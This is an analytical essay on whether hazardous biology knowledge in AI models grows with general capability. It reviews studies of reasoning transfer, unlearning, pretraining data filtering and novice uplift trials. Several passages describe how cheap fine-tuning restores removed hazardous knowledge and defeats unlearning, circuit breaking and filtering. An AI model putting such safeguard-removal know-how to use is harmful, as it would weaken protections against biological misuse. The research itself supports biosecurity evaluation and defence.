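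One test Epoch AI proposes is to find an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for and see whether it follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this when they adapted three tests that psychologists use on patients. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, and models are generally weaker with images than with text.

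Another possible explanation is that each test draws on many small skills, and different tests share some of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in 1916 work that Krakauer cites, showed that this overlap can produce a general factor without any general ability. Suppose there are many unrelated, equally important skills, and each test uses a random share p of them. Any two tests will then have a fraction p of their skills in common, and their expected correlation is p. If each benchmark used 73% of the skills, a typical pair would correlate at 0.73, which is the typical correlation Epoch AI found.

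This is close to the argument that research and misuse share skills such as troubleshooting and coding, and its prediction falls between the other two. If a developer left biology and chemistry out of all the text and exercises used to train its next model but kept improving everything else, hazardous-knowledge scores would keep rising in the deep world and stop rising in the contingent world. In Thomson's, they would rise more slowly, because the shared skills would improve but the purely biological ones would not. The prediction for a particular test depends on which causes of progress matter most for it.

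### Larger models and broad training text

A larger model can store more of its training text, including facts that appear only a few times. Because that text covers science as well as other subjects, making the model larger improves its recall of both virology and law, even if no one chose to improve virology.

Several studies link the general factor to model size. Burnell and colleagues found that size (on a logarithmic scale) correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. In the leaderboard data of Hardy and colleagues, size was linked to about 40% of the variation in scores. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such data is mostly a proxy for size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, that factor disappeared and more specific capabilities took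 its place. Ren and colleagues' finding that training compute predicts WMDP scores fits this explanation.

All of these studies rely largely on models whose size is public, and those sizes vary widely. The models that Burnell and colleagues analysed ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters. Size is bound to look important across such a wide range, but it may explain much less of the difference between two leading commercial models. Larger models also aren't always better on every test, since Hardy and colleagues found that gains from size on one benchmark can go with losses on another.

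If size is the main cause, our imaginary developer should see scores on factual questions about hazardous biology fall and then stay low, because a larger network can't recall papers that weren't in its training data. The scores might not fall to the level of random guessing, since news reports, patents and medical advice also contain some biology, and a larger model would learn more of it. Experiments test this prediction directly by removing data from training.

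### Reasoning training on other subjects

Reasoning training usually means reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics is popular for this because answers are easy to check. If a model learns general habits from it, such as working in steps and checking for contradictions, those habits could also help with a failed experiment. Krakauer's data are at least consistent with this, since scores on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.86 even after the time trend was removed.

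Controlled experiments are better evidence because they start with one model and change only the training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems, one through reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions from a larger model.

| Test (% correct) | Base model | Reinforcement on mathematics | Imitation on mathematics |
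|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the GPQA score by 15 points, or about 30 of the 198 questions, which is too many to be due to chance. The score on HeadQA, a medical test, rose by less than three points. The difference may be because GPQA depends more on reasoning and HeadQA more on knowing medical facts. The GPQA score also combines three sciences, and training on mathematics may have helped most with physics and the more quantitative chemistry.

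Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain on mathematics tests and multiplying by 100. The model trained by reinforcement had an index of about 80, but most of that came from a single planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15. Imitation training produced an equally large rise on the planning test, so the base model may have been failing to give its answers in a usable form.

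Anthropic claims that training a model on a stronger model's answers can improve its biology even when the answers contain little biology. In the imitation results, the GPQA score rose, which fits this claim, but the medical score fell. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer the gains to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred them more often.

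Even with reinforcement learning, the result depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Gemma had already been through instruction tuning and Qwen had not, so Qwen may have had more easy gains available. In this study, a Qwen model trained by imitation did better on GPQA Diamond than the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, whereas Huan and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction.

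Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning narrows the model's choices to the strategies that training favours and keeps its earlier preferences among them. The chance of picking a strategy that works on a new question is then

P(works, after training) = P(favoured and works, before) / P(favoured, before).

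For example, a model might approach a biology question by recalling a fact 50% of the time, ruling out options 30% of the time and calculating 20% of the time. Suppose mathematics training eliminates recall and leaves the other two in the same ratio. The model would then rule out options 60% of the time (0.3/0.5), which helps if only that approach works on the question, but it would always fail a question that requires recall. Real training is less extreme, but the example shows how the same training can help with one biology question and hurt with another.

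They also found that, across 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. That is weak evidence of new abilities, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

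If reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned, the model's knowledge limits how far its gains can transfer. Two other papers support this. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that gains outside mathematics "remain limited" after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared training for medical and mathematical tasks and concluded that hard medical questions benefit more from added medical knowledge, while mathematics benefits more from better reasoning.

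Our developer should therefore see little gain from better reasoning on multiple-choice questions about specialised facts, which make up much of WMDP. Troubleshooting scores could continue to rise for a while, as long as the model had picked up enough biology to reason about. This prediction rests on experiments in ordinary science and medicine, none of which used a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Testing one model on WMDP before and after reasoning training on mathematics would check the prediction directly.

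### Coding and tool use

Better coding improves biology scores mainly on tasks that a computer can carry out, such as analysing DNA sequences or programming a laboratory robot, as in ABC-Bench. Tools also help, because a model with access to a database doesn't have to remember its contents. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, it also released a free add-on that connects its coding system to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anyone can use such add-ons with OpenAI's ordinary model, but only approved organisations can use them with Rosalind.

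There is less controlled evidence on coding than on reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training of one Qwen model, it got better at coding, but the improvement didn't carry over to every other subject. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at analysing programs but little at predicting how molecules behave, which also suggests that coding gains don't carry over to every subject. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with extra coding practice, and give both the same biology tasks with and without tools.

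If a developer improved only coding, closed-book scores on hazardous knowledge should barely change. Scores on agent tasks should still rise, because the task or a tool supplies the instructions and data. A model that can search the web could also look up published facts missing from its training. The developer would then appear to have limited hazardous capability on a closed-book benchmark like WMDP, but might not on tests that allow tools.

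### Deliberate investment in the life sciences

Developers also improve models' biology skills on purpose. OpenAI had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Sanofi before it set up an internal science group in 2025 (Buntz, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, 2026). In April 2026 it launched the Rosalind model, with Amgen and Moderna among the early customers. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-science research, told reporters that the company had designed the model to reason better in fields such as biochemistry and genomics (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In September, OpenAI opened Rosalind to approved organisations worldwide and announced that published prices would apply from October (update to OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

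If the contingent explanation is right, we should expect products like this, since a company has little reason to build a separate biology model if general progress supplies the same ability. But the first version seems to have added only a little. Rosalind scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 0.732, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Rosalind was ahead on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench. OpenAI built Rosalind on its newest internal models, so these small gains may not all come from the biology training.

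The next version is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, from June 2026, describes a model that combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5 with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics. The model beat GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench, a benchmark OpenAI built. Since GPT-5.5 already had the coding ability, the comparison suggests that specialised training helped. An independent benchmark would be more convincing, because OpenAI chose both what to train for and what to test.

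OpenAI sells some of the same abilities that it measures as risks. Buntz lists wet-lab troubleshooting among the improvements OpenAI claimed in June. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a later version, lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and virology troubleshooting among its tests for biological and chemical risk. Spending on better laboratory help is therefore likely to raise dual-use scores even if nobody adds hazardous material.

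If investment were the main cause, our developer's hazardous-knowledge scores would level off as soon as the life-science work stopped, while its law and programming scores kept rising. But the small gap between Rosalind and GPT-5.4 suggests that stopping only the specialised work would make little difference to general models, which learn a lot of biology from broad text. To make the scores level off, the developer would also have to remove that text, and so give up part of a product that drug companies pay for.

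## Can hazardous knowledge be removed while general capability stays?

Researchers can test whether a model has to know hazardous biology to be good at everything else by removing that knowledge and checking what else the model loses. Correlations between test scores can't answer this question.

Researchers can test this in two ways. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

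### Unlearning

Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU alongside WMDP in 2024. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. RMU trains the model further so that hazardous text produces nearly random numbers, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject and answers other questions much as before.

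In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that further training, known as fine-tuning, consistently undoes existing unlearning methods within several hundred steps, and often sooner. (A step is one update to the model's parameters.) They also tested circuit breaking, a similar method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biothreats restored the model's hazardous knowledge. That text can't have taught the model the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model after circuit breaking.

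If a model keeps the hazardous knowledge after unlearning, its performance doesn't measure how well it would do without that knowledge. This makes unlearning a poor test of whether dual-use and general capabilities must rise together.

### Filtering documents before training

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion with more science and more examples of questions and instructions. One model trained on all of the text and the others on filtered versions. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text in the filtered versions so that every model trained on the same amount.

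The filter had to sort more than 400 million web documents cheaply, so it worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for 6,178 terms. A language model had drawn up this list from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP considered close to hazardous knowledge. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained to tell those papers apart from general biology, scored the remaining 8%. The filter removed the documents that scored above a threshold.

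Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

Some WMDP questions are easy to guess, which made the effect harder to measure. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three language models also got 405 of the 1,273 questions right when given only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model and measures the probability it assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

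| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown (%) | WMDP biology, options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Term list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Term list for web text, both stages for later text | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at ruling out implausible options, which a biology filter wouldn't remove.

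General scores hardly changed. The strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, perhaps partly because MMLU includes virology and other biology. Two of the filtered models had a higher general average than the unfiltered one, mostly because of a single reading test. Removing biology is unlikely to improve reading, so those gains probably reflect variation between training runs.

These results are good evidence that a model can lack the facts WMDP tests and still do as well on general exams as a model that knows them. They are much weaker evidence about advanced skills. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and a model that scores 45% on MMLU has little ability to plan experiments, with or without filtering.

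The filtered models were also much harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over 10,000 steps, and the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Those 300 million tokens equal only about 0.06% of the text in the models' original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for such a run costs about $50, assuming that someone already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be the harder part to get, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

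They also trained the filtered models on documents containing false biology, hoping this would interfere with learning the real thing. It worked no better than filtering alone and often raised WMDP scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to pick up on hints in the questions.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or delete each one in full. If a long article about farming contains two sentences about a disease, the filter either deletes the farming information or keeps the disease information. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead.

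In one study, researchers filtered medicine out of language models' training and tried to preserve their knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because the researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

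Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens from training data and trained models on the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered).

C(filtered) is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is the amount an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown, C(filtered)/C(unfiltered), was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

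A 7,000-fold slowdown made the model far less than 7,000 times worse at medicine, because prediction error usually falls slowly as computing power grows. If error were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, to take an illustrative value, a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19% (30^0.05 = 1.19) and a 7,000-fold slowdown by 56%.

Still, the loss was large enough to matter in practice. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, though their scores dropped only slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities. The token-filtered models' answers to everyday health questions were at most a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's.

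Larger filtered models were better at predicting medical text, but they improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models of the same sizes, so the slowdown grew. This suggests that medical ability depends partly on general skill and partly on having read about medicine. If a single underlying ability determined every score, as in Epoch AI's "deep" explanation, leaving out one subject should have made little difference.

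The growth might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They also found that even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective.

### Training against the removed subject

Filtering leaves a model untrained in a subject, but it doesn't make the subject harder to learn elsewhere. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added training meant to do that. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and removed the most medical documents, which together held 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

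The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer to a question, so a rise means worse performance. All rises are relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text it took to fine-tune each model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. For the RMU row, Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model they had already trained on filtered documents.

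| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Rise in loss, general subjects | Fine-tuning tokens to recover (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

RMU damaged the model's medical ability the most, but the model recovered almost as fast as after document filtering alone. The DETER model needed more than 20 times as much text to recover as the model with only document filtering. DETER was also the most selective method, since loss rose about seven times as much in medicine as in biology, compared with about three times for the two kinds of filtering.

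Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training text, and every method failed within the fine-tuning that Glarou and Jaggi tried. The factor of 20 also applies only to predicting medical papers. On medical questions, the DETER model's advantage over the token-filtered model had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens. The experiments differed in subject, model size and how they measured recovery. A model may need only a little medical text to learn the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, which makes the papers easier to predict. Learning enough facts to answer exam questions probably takes much more text.

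### What AI companies have filtered

Anthropic has run a similar experiment on actual weapons-related material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. The models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they kept their useful capabilities.

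Filtering lowered the model's score by less than the 33% figure may suggest. An unofficial summary, also titled *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, gives scores of 33.7% before filtering and about 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. But the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the filter had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

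At least one developer, OpenAI, has used such a filter for a released model. The model card for its open-weight models, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Other open-weight developers have done less. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content out of Beam's training data, and plans to add filters for individual harms.

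Outsiders can't tell how well the commercial filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that companies keep their training data secret because of competition and copyright risks.

### Narrow and wide filters

A stricter filter misses fewer hazardous documents but removes more harmless ones. Because hazardous documents are rare, wrongly removing even a small share of the harmless documents can mean removing far more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

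Suppose that 5,000 documents in a million contain hazardous knowledge. The table compares two imaginary filters.

| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazardous documents caught | 98% | 80% |
| Share of harmless documents removed by mistake | 5% | 0.2% |
| Hazardous documents left in | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 49,750 | 1,990 |

The wide filter leaves in a tenth as many hazardous documents but removes 25 times as many harmless ones, and about 91% of what it removes is harmless.

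The harmless documents that a filter removes come mostly from subjects close to the hazardous one, such as vaccines, immunology and outbreak tracking. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". In one test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The filter's second stage is meant to restore some of those.

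General exams can easily miss this damage. In the DETER experiments, filtering out medical documents raised the loss by only 0.03 in general subjects but by 0.44 in biology. A lawyer or a programmer would notice no difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, but a biologist might, and a doctor would.

Using medicine as a stand-in makes the results look better for legitimate users than they would in the real case. Medicine is one of the most valuable subjects a model can know, and no company would remove it. It is also easier to find than a narrow set of hazardous facts scattered through ordinary virology, because it is a broad subject with its own vocabulary and a huge number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrower behaviours. A developer who wants the large effects that Rathi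 and Radford measured may therefore have to remove a whole field.

Removing a whole field also makes it harder to restore part of it through later training. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, so they could learn to refuse medical questions in general, but they were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model would struggle to learn to answer questions about one branch of a removed field while refusing questions about another.

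### Viral data in biological sequence models

Developers of specialised biology models have already filtered their training data fairly broadly. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

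Maiwald and colleagues tested data filters of different widths on another protein model, ESM-2, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest but reduced the model's ability to predict viral sequences by only 1.6 times as much.

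Unlike in the medical experiments, widening the filter barely reduced performance outside the target subject. The models predicted non-viral sequences about equally well with every filter, so they would lose little of their usefulness for designing industrial enzymes. The loss falls entirely on people who work on viruses, including vaccine developers.

The protein models also show roughly how much general improvement helps with a subject the model has never seen. Maiwald and colleagues compared predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the average rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered training data and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The filtered models therefore still got about 36% of the improvement on viral proteins.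 The true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%, because there were few viral tests and only one training run per model. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in accuracy from filtering, and predictions for some others hardly changed.

Filtering was not durable in these models, because fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing time cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have difficulty finding suitable text, but an attacker wouldn't have that difficulty here because most of the sequences are public.

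### Facts are easier to remove than skills

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could still use the removed facts when someone supplied them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazard-related papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, which shows that they could still read and apply facts they had not learned.

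Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. But none of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

One argument is that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model. This is a good argument when the answer is in a single abstract, but it is weaker when the answer has to be pieced together from dozens of papers, which a capable model with web search could do. Kyle O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, predicts in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

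Filtering out hazardous text can't easily remove skills such as troubleshooting, coding and scientific reasoning, because models don't learn them mainly from that text. Training on software and mathematics can improve all three. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects knowledge of a subject, but other text can improve a model's ability in that subject without mentioning it. To keep a model from learning these skills, a developer would have to remove much of the text and training that makes it useful for legitimate work.

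GRAM is an experimental method for controlling who can use a model's dual-use capabilities. Anthropic, which has not used it in any Claude model, says some of these capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor data filtering could separate them cleanly.

Nobody has tested this directly on the skills that matter most. O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi measured factual answers and text prediction, and their models were too small to be of much help in a laboratory. Virology troubleshooting would be a good test because it needs both specialised knowledge and general reasoning. A large model trained without virology papers would probably do worse than an unfiltered one if neither could look anything up, but it might recover much of the difference if given access to the papers.

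## Do higher benchmark scores mean more practical help to a user?

A benchmark score measures how well a model performs alone. A user who wants practical help has to ask a useful question, notice any errors in the answer and then act on it, and can fail at any of these steps. A model's score can therefore differ considerably from what a person achieves with its help on paper, and even more from what that person achieves in a laboratory.

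### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight benchmarks, including several of SecureBio's tests. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. When working with models, they could consult several leading mid-2025 systems, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; otherwise they had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

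The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Strictly, that figure is an odds ratio. If p is the share of correct answers,

odds ratio = [p(with) / (1 − p(with))] / [p(without) / (1 − p(without))].

Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. With a 5% baseline, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. The models clearly helped, but novices who had them still got most answers wrong.

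The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how a model's ability can differ from the user's result. The last row is o3's score when it answered SecureBio's test directly, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

| Who answered | VCT score (%) |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1 |
| Virologists with the internet | 22.2 |
| Novices with models and the internet | 27.7 |
| o3 alone | 43.8 |

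Novices with models outscored the virologists, but they would probably have scored even higher by copying o3's answers. Most participants (83%) tried to check the models' output, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Deferring works well on a test where the model outscores experts, but it is riskier in a laboratory, where one confident mistake can ruin weeks of work. The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. Those with models were right about 45% of the time when they reported complete confidence.

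In one case, people seemed to improve on what the models could do alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But some participants had found questions from the test posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

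On a long virology design task, novices did no better with models (53.4%) than without (58.2%). Both groups had received the key research paper at the start, and perhaps models are much less useful once someone has the right source. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

Only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, so those results depend heavily on who they were. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the gap between 5% and 28% on the VCT is large, and the UK AI Security Institute found something similar with a different task. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as those without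 one. That could mean a rise from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%, depending on the baseline success rate.

### Trained biologists on paper

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Models can therefore help people who already know a lot of biology, at least with planning.

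However, no plan in the trial was judged fully viable. When scoring gives partial credit, a plan that gets nine steps right and one badly wrong may earn most of the points and still fail. Higher scores mean that the plans contain fewer mistakes, but they don't measure how close the plans are to working.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test so far, run by the research non-profit Active Site. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

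The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, so they chose their own methods and materials. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so filtering could not have affected the outcome.

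Five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The table combines the main result with the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Succeeded with models (%) | Succeeded with internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 |
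| Growing human cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, so they overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help.

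The models did seem to help people make progress. People who had them were further ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they may seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can show up again at every later step.

### What the trial could have missed

So few people succeeded that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The successes also seem to have been concentrated in a few able people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have completed the core sequence, but four did in one group and five in the other.

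Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even for a tripling of the odds, the power was only 73%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

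Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the tasks have enough in common for results on one to be evidence about the others, and they allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.

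If 12% of novices complete a task using only the internet, the best estimate is that 17% would complete it with models, with an interval from 9% to 31%. The trial is therefore consistent with models slightly lowering the success rate, making little difference or more than doubling it. The probability that they helped at all is about 86%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

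This trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues are useful to compare because they used models of about the same age. Models multiplied novices' accuracy by about 3.5 at a computer and their success by about 1.4 in a laboratory. Part of the difference arises because a task that 55% of people complete without help cannot show a 3.5-fold gain. But most of the laboratory tasks had plenty of room for a larger gain, so much of the help that models gave at a computer probably did not carry over to laboratory work.

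### Bad advice or lack of skill?

The effect may have been small because the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models became less confident in them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

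The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes careful handling and visual judgment, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The models appeared to help most with that task and not at all with assembling DNA, even though part of that work is choosing the right pieces at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND looked into this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). The original analysis recorded that 56 people with models had requested the right pieces of DNA, yet only 12 completed the task, so the failures seemed to happen during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used a workable combination of pieces and method in their last attempt. Of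 those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their finding is the best reason to think that higher scores since mid-2025 have brought some practical benefit, because better answers to questions about DNA would have removed one of the obstacles novices faced.

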